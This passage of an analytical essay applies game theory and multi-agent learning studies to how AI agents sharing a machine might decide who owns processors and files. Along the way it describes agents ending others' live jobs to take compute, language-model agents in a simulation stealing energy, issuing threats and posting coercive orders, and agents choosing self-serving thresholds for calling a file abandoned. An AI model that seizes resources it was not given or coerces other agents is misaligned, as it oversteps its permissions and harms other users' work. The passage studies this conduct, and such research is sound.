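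Undefended theft doesn't change the average, because the taker gains the 4 hours that the holder loses, but it encourages the taker to clear away more quiet jobs. With a step size of 0.1, B's estimate of the value of doing so starts at zero. If B mistakes a live job for a dead one and has to fight, it loses 3 hours on average and its estimate falls to −0.3. If nobody defends the job, B gains 4 hours and its estimate rises to 0.4. B gets the same reward for removing a job that really was dead, so nothing in its experience teaches it to tell the two apart.

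Suppose B can estimate the probability that a quiet job is dead. If a live job's holder would fight back, B should clear the job only when that probability exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. If no holder ever fights back, B does best to clear every quiet job, however likely it is to be alive. A growing rate of "mistakes" in a population where holders don't fight back may therefore have little to do with poor perception.

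Animals face a version of this problem when an owner leaves for a while. *Game theory in biology*, a review of the field, describes a field experiment on the speckled wood butterfly, which holds patches of sunlight. The experimenter netted an owner and released it after another male had arrived. The new occupant won every time, which seemed to show that the current holder wins. But later observers found that when an owner left on its own and another male moved in, the first owner usually won the patch back after a contest in the air.

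In that second situation, neither butterfly has clearly misread anything, since one was there first and the other is there now. Two agents can read every file on a machine correctly and still each conclude that it owns the processor, because one goes by the reservation and the other by the running job. In the calculations, this disagreement has the same effect as a misreading, but more accurate perception would not remove it.

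### Whether mistakes favour the holder

Independent errors affect the two conventions in the same way, but one-sided errors may not. *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* (Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt, 2014) examines whether confusion about ownership could explain why animals so rarely let the challenger win. In its model, only intruders make mistakes. With probability $\theta$, an intruder mistakes itself for the owner and acts as its strategy prescribes for owners.

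They studied a single contest and a longer game in which many animals start without a site and search for one. In each period, a searching animal finds a site with a fixed probability, and the site may be empty or occupied. In a fight, the loser is injured and can never search again, and the winner may also be injured. An injured owner gives up its site as soon as another animal attacks. The game continues from one period to the next with probability $w$. An animal that ends the game as an uninjured owner scores 1, an injured owner scores less, and an animal without a site scores nothing.

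Mistakes about ownership helped the holder-wins rule in both games. In the single contest, they could broaden the conditions under which the rule was evolutionarily stable. In the longer game, they allowed it to evolve even when owners were not naturally better at winning fights, which it had previously required. Always yielding was never stable in the longer game, just as in the basic Hawk-Dove game.

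The standard payoffs show part of the reason. Under challenger-wins, a challenger that mistakes itself for the holder gives way. Holders then find that some challengers back down, and defending becomes more attractive. Challenger-wins survives only while

$$\theta < \frac{1 - V/C}{1 + V/C}.$$

Under holder-wins, the mistaken challenger attacks and meets a holder that fights back. An agent that believes it holds is then in a fight with probability $2\theta/(1+\theta)$, counting both real holders and mistaken challengers, so holder-wins survives only while

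$$\theta < \frac{V/C}{2 - V/C}.$$

| | Holder-wins is stable up to | Challenger-wins is stable up to |
|---|---|---|
| $V/C = 0.4$ | $\theta = 0.25$ | $\theta = 0.43$ |
| $V/C = 0.8$ | $\theta = 0.67$ | $\theta = 0.11$ |

When losing a fight does only slightly more harm than the resource is worth, a modest rate of mistakes eliminates challenger-wins and leaves holder-wins in place. When fights are very harmful, challenger-wins has the advantage instead. The two conventions tolerate the same rate of mistakes when $V$ is half of $C$. On these payoffs, mistakes never make holder-wins stable where it was unstable, and they help it only by eliminating challenger-wins. The 2014 result for the single contest goes further.

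The outcome also depends on who makes the mistakes. If only holders err, forgetting their claims with probability $\theta$, the two limits swap. At $V/C = 0.8$, holder-wins fails once holders forget more than about 11% of the time, because challengers too often meet holders who don't resist. A cluster whose agents often lose their context could therefore favour challengers, while one whose agents are too quick to think a resource is theirs could favour holders.

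*The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* concludes that mistakes about ownership favor the holder-wins rule among animals, but do not appear to explain completely why the opposite rule is extremely rare. The explanation is weaker still for software agents, because the paper's longer game assumes that a single defeat ends an animal's search for good, whereas most agents can restart.

Noise can also push a population towards a rule that ignores the unreliable cue. *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict* describes simulated pairs of animals that had to judge which of them was stronger. When they made larger errors, turn-taking evolved over a wider range of benefits. Animals that kept contesting the resource adapted by fighting longer before giving up, which let them identify the stronger one reliably but made their fights more damaging. The parallel with misread claims is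 loose, because these errors concerned strength rather than ownership. Agents that take turns can also misread whose turn it is.

### Who pays for checking

The simplest way to correct a mistake about who owns a resource is to check again, for example by looking for the process behind a lock file or asking the person who started the job. That doesn't settle how much agents will check, because each agent's checking also benefits its opponents.

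If the agents in a contest have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, the chance of a conflict is $e_1(1-e_2) + e_2(1-e_1)$. Suppose every agent starts with an error rate of 0.2, and checking halves it. If neither agent checks, each earns an average of 1.2. If only one checks, conflicts fall from 32% of contests to 26%, and the average payoff rises to 1.35 for both agents. If both check, each earns an average of 1.55.

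Now suppose each check takes 15 minutes, perhaps because a person has to reply. Counting that time, B would earn 1.10 if it alone checked, less than the 1.20 it earns when no agent checks. If everyone else checks, B earns 1.30 by checking and 1.35 by not checking, so it still doesn't check. All the agents would be better off if they all checked, earning 1.30 instead of 1.20, but none has a reason to check.

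The problem disappears if a check takes less than 9 minutes, because checking then benefits an agent no matter what the others do. Reading a list of running processes takes seconds, so agents with access to one have good reason to read it when a mistake would put them in a fight. But if the holder cannot defend its job, even an instant check doesn't help a challenger, because finding the job still running would only remove its excuse to take the processor.

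## Territory, defence and punishment among learning agents

Even when agent B knows that the job on the processor is live and belongs to A, it may leave the job alone because it is shut out, because it fears A or because it accepts A's claim. Fear and acceptance can be told apart once A goes offline, because B can then take the processor safely and still has a reason to hold back only if it accepts the claim.

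Learning agents have clearly excluded others from resources in some cases, and evolutionary models show how fear can protect an agent that holds a resource. Getting agents to accept each other's claims is harder, because some agent has to punish on another's behalf at a loss to itself.

### Exclusion in an orchard

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put twelve agents in a simulated orchard, where an agent earns a reward for each apple it picks. An empty spot grows a new apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares. The chance per step is 10% with more than four apples, 5% with three or four, and 1% with one or two. If none remain, the spot stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. An agent therefore benefits from leaving some apples behind, but only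 if no rival picks them first.

Agents can also fire a "time-out beam", which removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. Neither agent gains or loses points directly, but the target can't pick apples while it is out, and the shooter loses picking time while aiming. Each agent learned separately by deep Q-learning.

Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures, because individual rewards did not show what was happening to the group. Yield, which they call efficiency, is the number of apples that all agents together collect per step. Sustainability is the average time at which they collect them, so a group that strips the orchard early scores low. Peace is the average number of agents in play. If agents hit one another 120 times in an episode, they lose 3,000 agent-steps between them, and peace drops from 12 to 9. The last measure is equality:

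$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N\sum_i R_i},$$

where $R_i$ is the total reward of agent $i$ and $N$ is the number of agents. Equality is 1 when all agents collect the same amount, and about 0.08 when one of the twelve collects everything.

For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful. The agents began by wandering at random, then learned to head for the densest patches. They found no use for the beam and stopped firing it, so peace rose. Then they became so good at picking that they stripped the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

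From about episode 1,500, yield and sustainability recovered and eventually rose slightly above their original levels, while peace fell. Agents had learned to hit a rival with the beam when apples were scarce and pick the apples it was about to take. They then began to do this when apples were more plentiful too. The apples had time to grow back because some agents were always in time-out, leaving fewer to pick at any moment, and not because the group had learned restraint. When Perolat and colleagues ran the game without the beam, agents often exhausted the orchard before the end of the episode.

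Conflict was lowest before the agents had learned what the beam was for, so the lack of conflict was not a sign of respect. The later conflict was not especially good for the group either. After 3,000 episodes, an agent earned more by using the beam than by not using it, however many of the others used it. Every agent therefore had a reason to use the beam, although the group would have collected the most apples if seven agents had not used it.

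To see whether territories would form, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent took over a region and drove the others out. It moved less than they did and collected more apples, because it kept a healthy stock inside its boundary while the others exhausted the rest of the map.

They also built maps with walled regions on which all agents had the beam. The layout strongly affected how equal the rewards were:

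| Map | Did the agent that did best early keep an advantage? |
|---|---|
| Walled regions with one entrance each | Yes, but only for a time |
| The same, with denser apples in one region | Yes, and the others never caught up |
| Walled regions with extra entrances | No |
| No interior walls | No |

A region with a single entrance is easy to guard. The first agent to learn to guard such a region could take most of the apples while the others were still learning. Where one region was richer than the rest, that agent's lead became permanent.

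Agents hold these territories by keeping others out. Each agent sees itself in blue and all others in red, so it cannot recognise a particular holder by sight. It can learn that a place is dangerous, but it has little basis for learning whose place it is. Time-outs also do little to deter an agent that is already shut out of the good areas. Like Grafen's desperado, it has almost nothing to lose, since it misses only the few apples it would have picked in 25 steps. Perolat and colleagues do not report disabling the beam after training, a test that would have shown whether the other agents had learned to stay away or simply could not get in.

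People seem to establish territories in other ways as well. Perolat and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which human players of a similar game divided the resource into separate territories. They note that people bargain, build consensus and appeal to officials, none of which their agents could do.

### Claims painted on walls

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) later included the orchard in a standard set of test environments for learning agents. In one version, a single agent can defend a room full of apples. The designers observe that this turns a hard problem for a group into several easy problems for individuals. In another version, it takes two agents to defend a room, so each must rely on its partner to guard the entrance and leave enough apples to regrow. The incentive to strip a patch remains wherever others can get in. As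 *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) explains, an agent gains no lasting benefit from eating the last apple, but has a reason to eat it anyway to stop another agent from doing so.

Melting Pot also includes games called Territory, in which agents claim parts of the map by colouring them and receive rewards for what they have claimed. The colour remains when the claimant leaves, so every other agent can still see that the spot is claimed. This makes the games a better test of respect than the orchard, where nothing marks an absent agent's apples. A painted wall is like a reserved machine, except that the claimant keeps receiving rewards from it while elsewhere.

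In Territory: Open, nine agents share one area. They can divide it peacefully, but they can also permanently destroy parts of it. An agent that zaps another removes it for the rest of the episode, and every wall the victim had claimed returns to a neutral colour. An aggressor can therefore free all of a rival's walls at once instead of disputing them one by one.

Territory: Rooms starts each agent in its own room, which suggests an obvious way to divide the territory. An agent can break through a wall and invade its neighbour, but the destroyed part of the wall permanently stops yielding rewards. The designers expect one invasion to set off others, because an invading agent leaves its own room undefended. Its neighbours then have reason to invade that room, which leaves theirs undefended too. Each agent therefore has a motive to stay at home while everyone else does. This convention about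 rooms depends on each holder being present, so it would not protect the room of an agent that had gone offline.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) added a version without ready-made rooms. Five agents start at the edge of a maze that changes every episode, so they have to work out a new division each time. The designers trained some opponents to fight aggressively while still seeking rewards from walls, and these frequently invaded their neighbours and took over their walls. In one test, the agent under evaluation can earn a very high reward by taking the whole map, because its opponent claims nothing and does not defend itself.

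The score in that test measures how much an agent acquires. A high score does not indicate disrespect, because the opponent has claimed nothing. A test of respect would need an opponent that paints its walls and then never defends them. An agent that repainted those walls would earn a high reward but fail the last of the four conditions for a norm, which is that agents hold back even when they could take a resource and nobody is defending it.

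### Fear of a holder that fights back

Defending a resource takes time and energy, and biologists have usually assumed that an animal must make up for this by preventing theft. Hinsch and Komdeur (2017), in *Punish the thief*, showed that defence can also be worthwhile because it discourages the next thief, even if it saves nothing from the current one.

In their model, a challenger can steal part of what the holder has. It gets an amount $T$ if the holder gives way and a smaller amount $S$ if the holder defends. Defending costs the holder $C_o$ and the challenger $C_t$. If challengers treat all holders alike, a holder gains by defending only when

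$$T - S > C_o.$$

If defence does not reduce the theft at all, then $T = S$ and the holder can only lose by defending.

Now let the holder defend with probability $a$, and let challengers know this and attempt theft with probability $t(a)$. The holder's expected loss per encounter is

$$t(a)\,\big[(1-a)\,T + a\,(S + C_o)\big].$$

The holder can reduce the loss by making $t(a)$ smaller. For example, suppose a challenger who tries to steal processor time always takes 4 hours, whether or not the holder fights, and a holder who fights loses 1 more hour. If challengers try in 90% of encounters with a holder that never fights, that holder loses an average of 3.6 hours per encounter. If they try in only 10% of encounters with a holder that always fights, that holder loses an average of 0.5 hours. Fighting never saves time within a contest, but by deterring attempts it saves an average of 3.1 hours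 per encounter. Always fighting is better than never fighting as long as it reduces attempts to below 72% of encounters.

If some holders are more aggressive than others, a challenger that avoids the aggressive ones and robs the peaceful ones does better than one that treats them alike, so caution spreads. Once challengers are cautious, aggressive holders suffer less theft, so aggression spreads too. Hinsch and Komdeur show that small differences between holders are enough to start this process.

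They checked the argument in a simulation of 1,000 animals, half of which had territories. At each time step, each animal without a territory visits one of 20 nearby territories, then decides whether to intrude or to search for food in a common area. An intruder that meets no resistance shares the territory's food equally with the owner. By the model's formulas, the intruder then gets 2.5 units of food, compared with about 1 unit in the common area if all the other animals without territories are searching there too.

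Owners decide whether to attack each intruder. A fight reduces both sides' payoffs, and each side wins half the time. If the owner wins, it reduces what the intruder can take by a fraction $e$, the effectiveness of defence. A defeated intruder gets nothing if $e = 1$, and takes as much as if nobody had attacked if $e = 0$. By the same formulas, when $e = 0$, intruding on an owner that always attacks is worse than staying in the common area only if a fight reduces the intruder's payoff by more than about 1.5 units.

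Intruders learn about each territory from experience. If an intruder has visited a territory four times and its owner attacked three times, the intruder estimates a 75% chance of attack. Its sensitivity to that risk is inherited. With a starting tendency to steal of 0.9 and a sensitivity of −0.8, the estimate alone would give a tendency of $0.9 - 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.3$. The model averages this with the starting tendency, which counts as one extra visit, so the intruder returns with probability $(4 \times 0.3 + 0.9)/5 = 0.42$.

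At each decision, an intruder in the simulation loses $C_s$ units multiplied by its sensitivity, which is the difference between its tendency to rob an owner that never attacks and its tendency to rob one that always does. Hinsch and Komdeur set $C_s$ to 0, 0.05 or 0.1. All populations started peaceful and incautious and evolved for 20,000 generations, with ten runs for each setting.

| Setting | What evolved |
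|---|---|
| Intruders cannot react to the owner, $e = 1$ | Defence only when fights cost very little; otherwise widespread theft |
| Intruders can react, $e = 1$ | Strong defence and little theft, even when fights are costly |
| Intruders can react, $e = 1/2$ or $0$ | Strong defence and little theft remain possible |
| Fights cost intruders 1 unit and owners much more, $e = 1$ | Defence fails when $C_s$ is 0.05 or 0.1 |
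| The same, but a tenth of the population pays only 20% of the usual cost of defending | Defence returns |
| The same, but intruders choose the better of two territories | Defence returns |

The few tough owners help all owners, because they make it more useful for intruders to notice who fights. Giving intruders a choice of two territories has a similar effect, because an intruder that can tell owners apart can pick the easier victim.

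Hinsch and Komdeur conclude that useless defence amounts to punishment. It makes intruders hold back out of fear, and it protects only owners that fight. An intruder that has learned to avoid one owner will still steal from a peaceful neighbour. But in a population where nearly every owner fights, an observer would see intruders leaving nearly every territory alone.

An owner's reputation can also outlast its willingness to fight. Suppose an owner has attacked on nine of an intruder's ten visits, so the intruder estimates a 90% chance of attack. If the owner then stops fighting, one more visit lowers the estimate only to 82%, and an intruder that stays away never learns of the change. The owner may therefore be safe for a while even if no norm protects it.

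The mechanism requires challengers to recognise holders and remember past fights. An agent that restarts with an empty context forgets every fight unless it keeps notes, so a holder gets no later benefit from having fought it. A shared log of who retaliated against whom would restore the effect and let newcomers learn from fights they had not taken part in.

Language-model agents can make threats explicit. In *TerraLingua* (2026), such agents live on a grid where they need food to survive. They lose energy at every step and die when it runs out, but they can also give energy to a neighbour or take it. In one exchange, an agent called being11 announced that it was taking another 5 units from being14. Being14 took energy back, called this self-defence, and warned that it would defend itself again. Being11 then moved north, saying that it wanted to find resources and avoid conflict. Being14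 announced that it would watch being11 and respond to any hostile action.

This looks like deterrence, since the thief left after its victim had retaliated and threatened to do so again. But this was a single exchange over a few steps, and the agents' explanations may come more from the human writing the models were trained on than from anything learned on the grid. Also, being14 was defending energy it carried, not a place.

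*TerraLingua* lists territoriality among the behaviours that scarcity and death can produce in such a world, and the rules give agents reasons to hold ground. Food can cluster in a few regions, and only one agent can stand on a square, so an agent can keep others off a square by occupying it. An agent near a food patch can also rob visitors of energy, which deters them from coming. Agents could write down a claim, but any agent on the same square could change or destroy the text. During one run, agents posted orders for everyone to report to certain locations and threatened those who refused. Posting a rule did not ensure that others accepted it, and in other texts agents declared independence from such orders. A later text threatened destruction for unauthorised collaboration.

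### Who bears the cost of punishing

A holder that is weak or offline cannot deter theft by itself. If other agents punish the thief, the holder's claim no longer depends on its own strength. A would-be thief may still hold back only to avoid punishment, but it now risks punishment for the theft itself, whoever the victim is. This third-party punishment can make restraint worthwhile even when a resource is undefended. If B gains 4 hours by taking the processor and loses 10 if it is sanctioned, it does better to leave A's job alone once the chance of a sanction exceeds 40%.

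Punishment has a free-rider problem because the punisher gives up time or other resources, while the benefit goes to everyone who might have been the next victim. For example, suppose ten agents share a machine, and agent C sees B end A's job. Sanctioning B would take C half an hour and prevent one future theft of 4 hours. The other nine agents are equally likely to be B's next victim, so C's own expected gain is 4/9 of an hour, or about 27 minutes. C does better to ignore the theft, and so does every other witness, although the nine agents together would gain 4 hours from half an hour of work. In a group of eight or fewer, C would gain by punishing B, but it would gain even more if another agent did the work.

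Hinsch and Komdeur's owners each build their own reputation, so an owner that fights intruders gets the benefit itself. If intruders could not tell owners apart, a fight would make them slightly more cautious everywhere, and all owners would share the benefit. Reputation can also benefit an agent that punishes thefts from others, if thieves then avoid stealing from it. This requires thieves to observe who punishes, and it works best for agents that have something of their own to protect.

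Agents could also punish those who fail to punish. A rule about how to enforce other rules is a "metanorm", and *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, a study of people, reports that such rules vary substantially between societies. Metanorms seem to create a second free-rider problem, because someone has to punish the agents that let a thief go, but this problem may be smaller than the first. If the prospect of punishment reduces theft to one contest in a thousand, an agent that spends half an hour punishing each thief spends less than two seconds per contest on average, so even a slight penalty for ignoring thefts would be enough to make agents willing to punish. This argument applies only once the norm is working. While theft is still common, punishing takes much more effort and punishers have few allies.

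Punishment may do more if the target learns what it was for. *Punish and Voice* compared punishment, messages and both together in a game where players, some human and some simulated, contribute to a common fund. It concluded that punishment raises cooperation when it comes with a signal about the norm. An agent that loses access to a machine without explanation might blame a technical fault, but with a message such as "you ended a live job", it knows what to change. Adding a message takes little extra effort and makes each punishment more useful, but it doesn't give any agent a reason to be the one that punishes.

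An operator can remove the problem by punishing thieves itself or by rewarding agents that do so. If the operator does the punishing, the agents may only be learning to avoid the operator's punishment. Rewarding agents for punishing thieves gives each agent its own incentive to enforce the rule, and researchers have tested this approach with reinforcement learners.

### Practising on a pointless rule

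Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, studied a group of agents that gather berries, one kind of which is poisonous. They found that adding a rule against eating a harmless berry helped the agents learn to enforce and obey rules in general.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) describes an early version of the experiment. Agents earn 4 points for each berry they eat, and there are 24 kinds of berry, each a different colour. One kind is poisonous, but the poison has no effect for 100 steps. After that, every berry the agent eats earns it 1 point instead of 4. By then it has usually eaten many other berries, so it has trouble learning which kind was poisonous.

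A taboo can solve this problem. An agent that eats a forbidden berry is marked by a change of colour that the others can see but it can't. Any agent may fire a punishing beam, which makes the shooter lose 20 points and the target 35. If the target has broken a taboo, the shooter also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears. The group still loses 20 points each time.

With these payoffs, a forbidden berry is not worth eating once the chance of punishment exceeds 4/35, or about 11%. An agent can learn this from experience without understanding the poison. Punishers also have to be accurate, because hitting an unmarked agent loses the shooter 20 points. On average, a shooter gains points only if more than 57% of its targets are marked.

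Köster and colleagues compared a group of agents without rules, a group with a taboo on a poisonous berry, and a group with taboos on both that berry and a harmless one. The taboo on the poisonous berry benefited the agents. Adding the pointless taboo made them faster and more reliable at learning to punish violations and avoid forbidden berries, and the group did better in the middle stages of learning.

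In their summary, Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice. To enforce a rule, an agent has to learn to recognise a mark, approach the violator, aim and fire. If agents eat all kinds of berries equally often, one berry in 24 leaves a mark under the single rule and one in 12 under both rules, so the pointless rule doubles the opportunities to practise. Agents that have learned to punish others for eating a harmless berry can punish them for eating a poisonous one in the same way.

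Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a different benefit of trivial rules in 2019. In their model, agents watch how a group treats violations of these rules to judge whether it still enforces the important ones. On a shared machine, agents that require one another to sign their temporary files would therefore get frequent evidence about enforcement. If nobody reacts to unsigned files any more, an agent may have reason to move a valuable job elsewhere before anyone attempts a theft.

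The berry experiment does not address the free-rider problem, because the environment gives each punisher 15 points. The environment also supplies the rules and marks every violator. The experiment is good evidence that learning agents can come to enforce and obey a rule when enforcement is rewarded, and that practice matters. It does not show whether agents would invent a rule about possession or enforce one at a loss to themselves.

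### Learning what the group disapproves of

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, removed the ready-made rules. Their agents can zap one another. Whenever one agent has another in range, all the agents receive a record of what the first agent saw and whether it zapped the other. They treat a zap as disapproval and the absence of one as approval.

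From these records, each agent trains a classifier, a neural network that estimates the probability that the group would punish what the agent sees. It then gets an internal reward for punishing in line with the group:

- $+\alpha$ if it zaps another agent and the classifier puts the probability at 50% or more
- $-\beta$ if it zaps another agent and the classifier puts the probability below 50%
- 0 if it does not zap

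In most runs, $\beta$ was twice $\alpha$. These rewards turn weak early tendencies into rules. If the agents happen to zap green agents slightly more often than red ones, the classifiers learn the pattern, the internal reward makes zapping green agents more rewarding, and the next batch of records shows the pattern more clearly.

One of the test games has sixteen agents and three colours of berry. A colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the agents do best by planting a single colour. Half get double reward from red berries and half from green, and all prefer eating to planting. Agents take on the colour they last planted and may turn grey after eating, so the others can recognise those that are not doing their share. The second game requires agents to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up.

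In both games, agents with the classifier agreed more often than ordinary learners on one colour or one kind of pollution, and they earned more, even after subtracting the punishment they received. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the gain came from zapping differently, not less. Agents that planted the dominant colour became less likely to be zapped than those that planted another colour or nothing.

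The norms were not always good. Some groups settled on blue berries, which were no member's favourite. A process that magnifies early chance events could make a challenger-wins rule as secure as a holder-wins rule.

Vinitsky and colleagues address the free-rider problem by giving their agents a built-in motive to punish. This works when every agent has the motive. An agent without it would save the time and effort of punishing and still benefit from others' punishing, so the motive might disappear if successful agents replaced unsuccessful ones. One example in the paper is a road shared by self-driving cars from competing companies. Each company would benefit if other companies' cars enforced good driving, but would have a reason to leave the motive out of its own cars, so the free-rider problem would arise among the designers instead of the agents.

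When a norm works, it also removes the examples from which agents learn it. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they let training continue in the cleaning game, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. They suggest that once agents stop doing something, the classifiers no longer get examples of it being punished and may forget that the group disapproves of it. Alternatively, agents that cooperated may still have received some stray punishment, which the classifiers then learned to copy. A rule against theft would be especially at risk of being forgotten on a machine where thefts had become rare.

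Agents that learned only from sanctions they observed directly did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as agents with access to public records of all sanctions.

Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the classifiers first learn a simple pattern, such as zapping an agent that might compete for a visible berry. Agents initially do this out of self-interest, but once it becomes a public pattern, they get an internal reward for punishing the same behaviour even when they have no berry at stake. None of these tests involved property, but agents that defend their own resources could in this way provide the examples from which a group learns to protect everyone's.

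To learn a norm about possession, the classifier would have to identify the holder from a single image. In the berry game, colour shows what an agent has just done, but an image of two agents beside one berry doesn't show which arrived first. The group could therefore learn "punish agents that crowd a berry" but not "punish the one that came second". Paint on the walls, as in Territory, would supply this information, as would a lock file or a list of start times on a shared machine. Vinitsky and colleagues propose classifiers that take short videos of the events before each sanction as input. More recent work on public sanctions, such as NormGym, has moved to language-model agents, which can read text about earlier events.

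## How agents learn what counts as a claim

An agent can accept that it should leave other agents' resources alone and still take one because it doesn't know whose it is. In the Territory games, paint on a wall shows who has claimed it, but few resources on a shared machine are marked so clearly. The agent therefore has to learn both to respect claims and to recognize the facts that make someone the owner. Agents that all respect claims may still fight if they disagree about which facts count.

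### One file and four owners

Suppose four agents want to change a shared data file in incompatible ways. Agent A created the file. Agent B then spent three hours correcting it, so most of its current content is B's work. Agent A later passed its task to agent C, with a note that the file now belonged to C. The operator's list of duties names agent D as the keeper of every file in the folder where the file is stored.

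| Ground of the claim | What happened | Owner on this ground |
|---|---|---|
| First possession | A created the file | A |
| Labour | B did most of the work on it | B |
| Transfer | A gave it to C | C |
| Assignment | The operator put D in charge of the folder | D |

C's claim depends on A's, because A could not give away a file that already belonged to B or D. If each agent relies on the basis for ownership that favors it, all four will defend the file as their own. Better records would not help, because no agent has misread anything. The same is true when one agent goes by a reservation and another by which job is running.

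People weigh the grounds for ownership differently from case to case. In *Social Validation Influences Individuals’ Judgments about Ownership*, Casiraghi, Faigenbaum and colleagues (2018) asked 359 adults to award a disputed thing to one of two characters. When one character discovered a material and the other made something from it, 87% chose the maker. When one built a living space and the other later occupied it, 85% chose the builder. But when one discovered a place such as a cave and the other occupied it, only 55% chose the occupier.

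The answers also depended on who knew about the earlier claim. If the occupier of the cave had known about the discovery, 69% of participants sided with the discoverer, compared with 24% if the occupier had not known. Witnesses to the discovery strengthened the discoverer's claim, even when the occupier was unaware of the discovery. Merely telling other people about it made little difference. By these standards, an agent that has read a lock file has less excuse for taking the locked file than one that hasn't, and a system log that records who created a file supports a claim better than the creator's own announcement.

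Companies face a similar problem when a cloud server has a security flaw and nobody knows who should fix it. *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) ranks people by how closely the records tie them to a resource. The top level includes anyone whose name is on the resource, whoever created it, and those who build, change or run it. People who only use it rank much lower. A and B would both be at the top if they were people, but this scheme never counts software accounts as owners, so the search moves on to the people behind them, such as those named on the ticket that led to the work.

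Gilat and colleagues, who work for a security vendor, tested how well their own system found the owners of 100 cloud resources in one organization. They compared it with a general-purpose coding agent that could read the organization's live platforms but had no preparation. Where records named an owner or creator, both systems found nearly all of the people named (47 and 48 of 49). Where they didn't, the vendor's system found 117 of the 123 people who worked directly on the resources, while the unprepared agent found 47. The unprepared agent still found at least one confirmed owner for 89 of the 100 resources, which may be enough for an agent that only needs someone to ask. The same language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did the investigating in both systems and judged the evidence for each owner, and Gilat and colleagues did not formally test whether its judgments agreed with those of humans.

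### Learning owners and rules from corrections

Tan and colleagues built a system that lets a robot learn about owners and rules together. It stores general rules (such as "do not throw away anything that belongs to someone"), permissions for particular objects, and the probability that each person owns each object. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1 because people may own it jointly.

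The robot combines a rule with these probabilities before it acts. If it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the only person it knows of, the rule against throwing away people's things applies with a strength of 0.75. The robot leaves the wallet alone if that exceeds a threshold set by the user. An agent on a shared machine needs a similar threshold for deciding when a file is abandoned, and it will often have an incentive to choose one that suits its own task.

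The system learns rules from corrections. When a person forbids an action that the existing rules allow, the system starts with a rule that bans that action on every object. It then narrows the rule by adding conditions, such as the object's colour, location or owner, so that the rule still covers the forbidden object but as few permitted ones as possible. When a person permits something that a rule forbids, the system makes an exception. People can also state a rule directly.

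To guess who owns an unfamiliar object, the system uses the object's position and colour and the last time each person handled it. It can also learn about owners from corrections, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{owned} \mid \text{forbidden}) = \frac{P(\text{forbidden} \mid \text{owned})\,P(\text{owned})}{P(\text{forbidden})}$$

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 30% chance that a cup belongs to Casey, the only person around, and its only rule is not to throw away people's things. Before Casey speaks, the robot puts the probability of a ban on throwing away the cup at 0.3. If Casey then forbids it, the formula gives $1 \times 0.3/0.3 = 1$, so the robot concludes that the cup is Casey's. If the cup is red and the robot also has a rule against throwing away red things, it puts the probability of a ban at 1 before Casey speaks. The formula then gives $1 \times 0.3/1 = 0.3$, so the ban doesn't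 change the robot's estimate of whether the cup is Casey's.

A correction can also mean that the robot is missing a rule. If someone tells B to leave alone a file it thought nobody owned, the file may have an owner, or a rule may cover its folder. Tan and colleagues had no principled way to weigh these explanations, so they used a simple test. The system looks for new rules if its current rules conflict with more than 10% of the permissions people have given. Otherwise it keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about owners.

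The test simulation had 20 coloured blocks and three agents. Each agent owned five blocks, and the other five had no owner. The system had to learn not to throw away owned blocks, pick up agent 2's blocks or collect red blocks. The table shows how often the learned rules correctly predicted whether an action was allowed.

| Share of permissions given | Owners known for certain | Owners known with 40% to 80% certainty |
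|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

Assuming that everything is allowed would give the right answer 58.3% of the time. Knowing for certain who owned what raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points with all the permissions, but by less than three with only a quarter of them, because the system did not yet know which rules depended on ownership.

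After learning who owned half of the blocks, the system predicted the owners of the other half with about 90% accuracy. The task was fairly easy because, in the simulation, blocks with the same owner lay close together and owners handled their blocks about a hundred times as often as other agents did. If each pairing of a block with an agent counts as a separate prediction, a system that predicted nobody owned anything would score 75%.

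In another test, the robot had to collect or throw away all 20 blocks, and was corrected after each mistake. It averaged 6.3 mistakes in each task, while a system that assumed everything was allowed averaged 8.75 when collecting and 15 when throwing away. After the collecting task, the robot's rules were 97.5% accurate, but its beliefs about owners were only 34.4% accurate. Only agent 2's ownership mattered in that task, so the robot could learn to behave well without knowing who owned most of the blocks.

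The robot also accepts people's claims as true. In one demonstration, it refused a second user's order to throw away an object that it thought belonged to the first user. When the second user claimed to be the sole owner, the robot threw the object away. If agents competing for files accepted claims this way, any of them could win a file by claiming to own it. The robot had no use for the objects, so although the experiment shows that a machine can learn about claims from a few corrections, it does not show that the machine would respect them when it could benefit from taking something.

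Guessing an object's owner from who last handled it can go wrong when people borrow things. *Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a child using another family member's computer. The paper's robot gives a language model each object's history of use and background on the people in the home, such as their roles and occupations. The model scores each possible owner, and conformal prediction, a statistical method, turns the scores into a set of plausible owners. If the set is large, the robot asks someone. In a simulated home, this method identified exactly the right set of owners for 98.8% of objects. Agents on a shared machine could combine records and questions in the same way, if the agent or person they ask has no reason to lie.

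### Treating other agents' conduct as evidence

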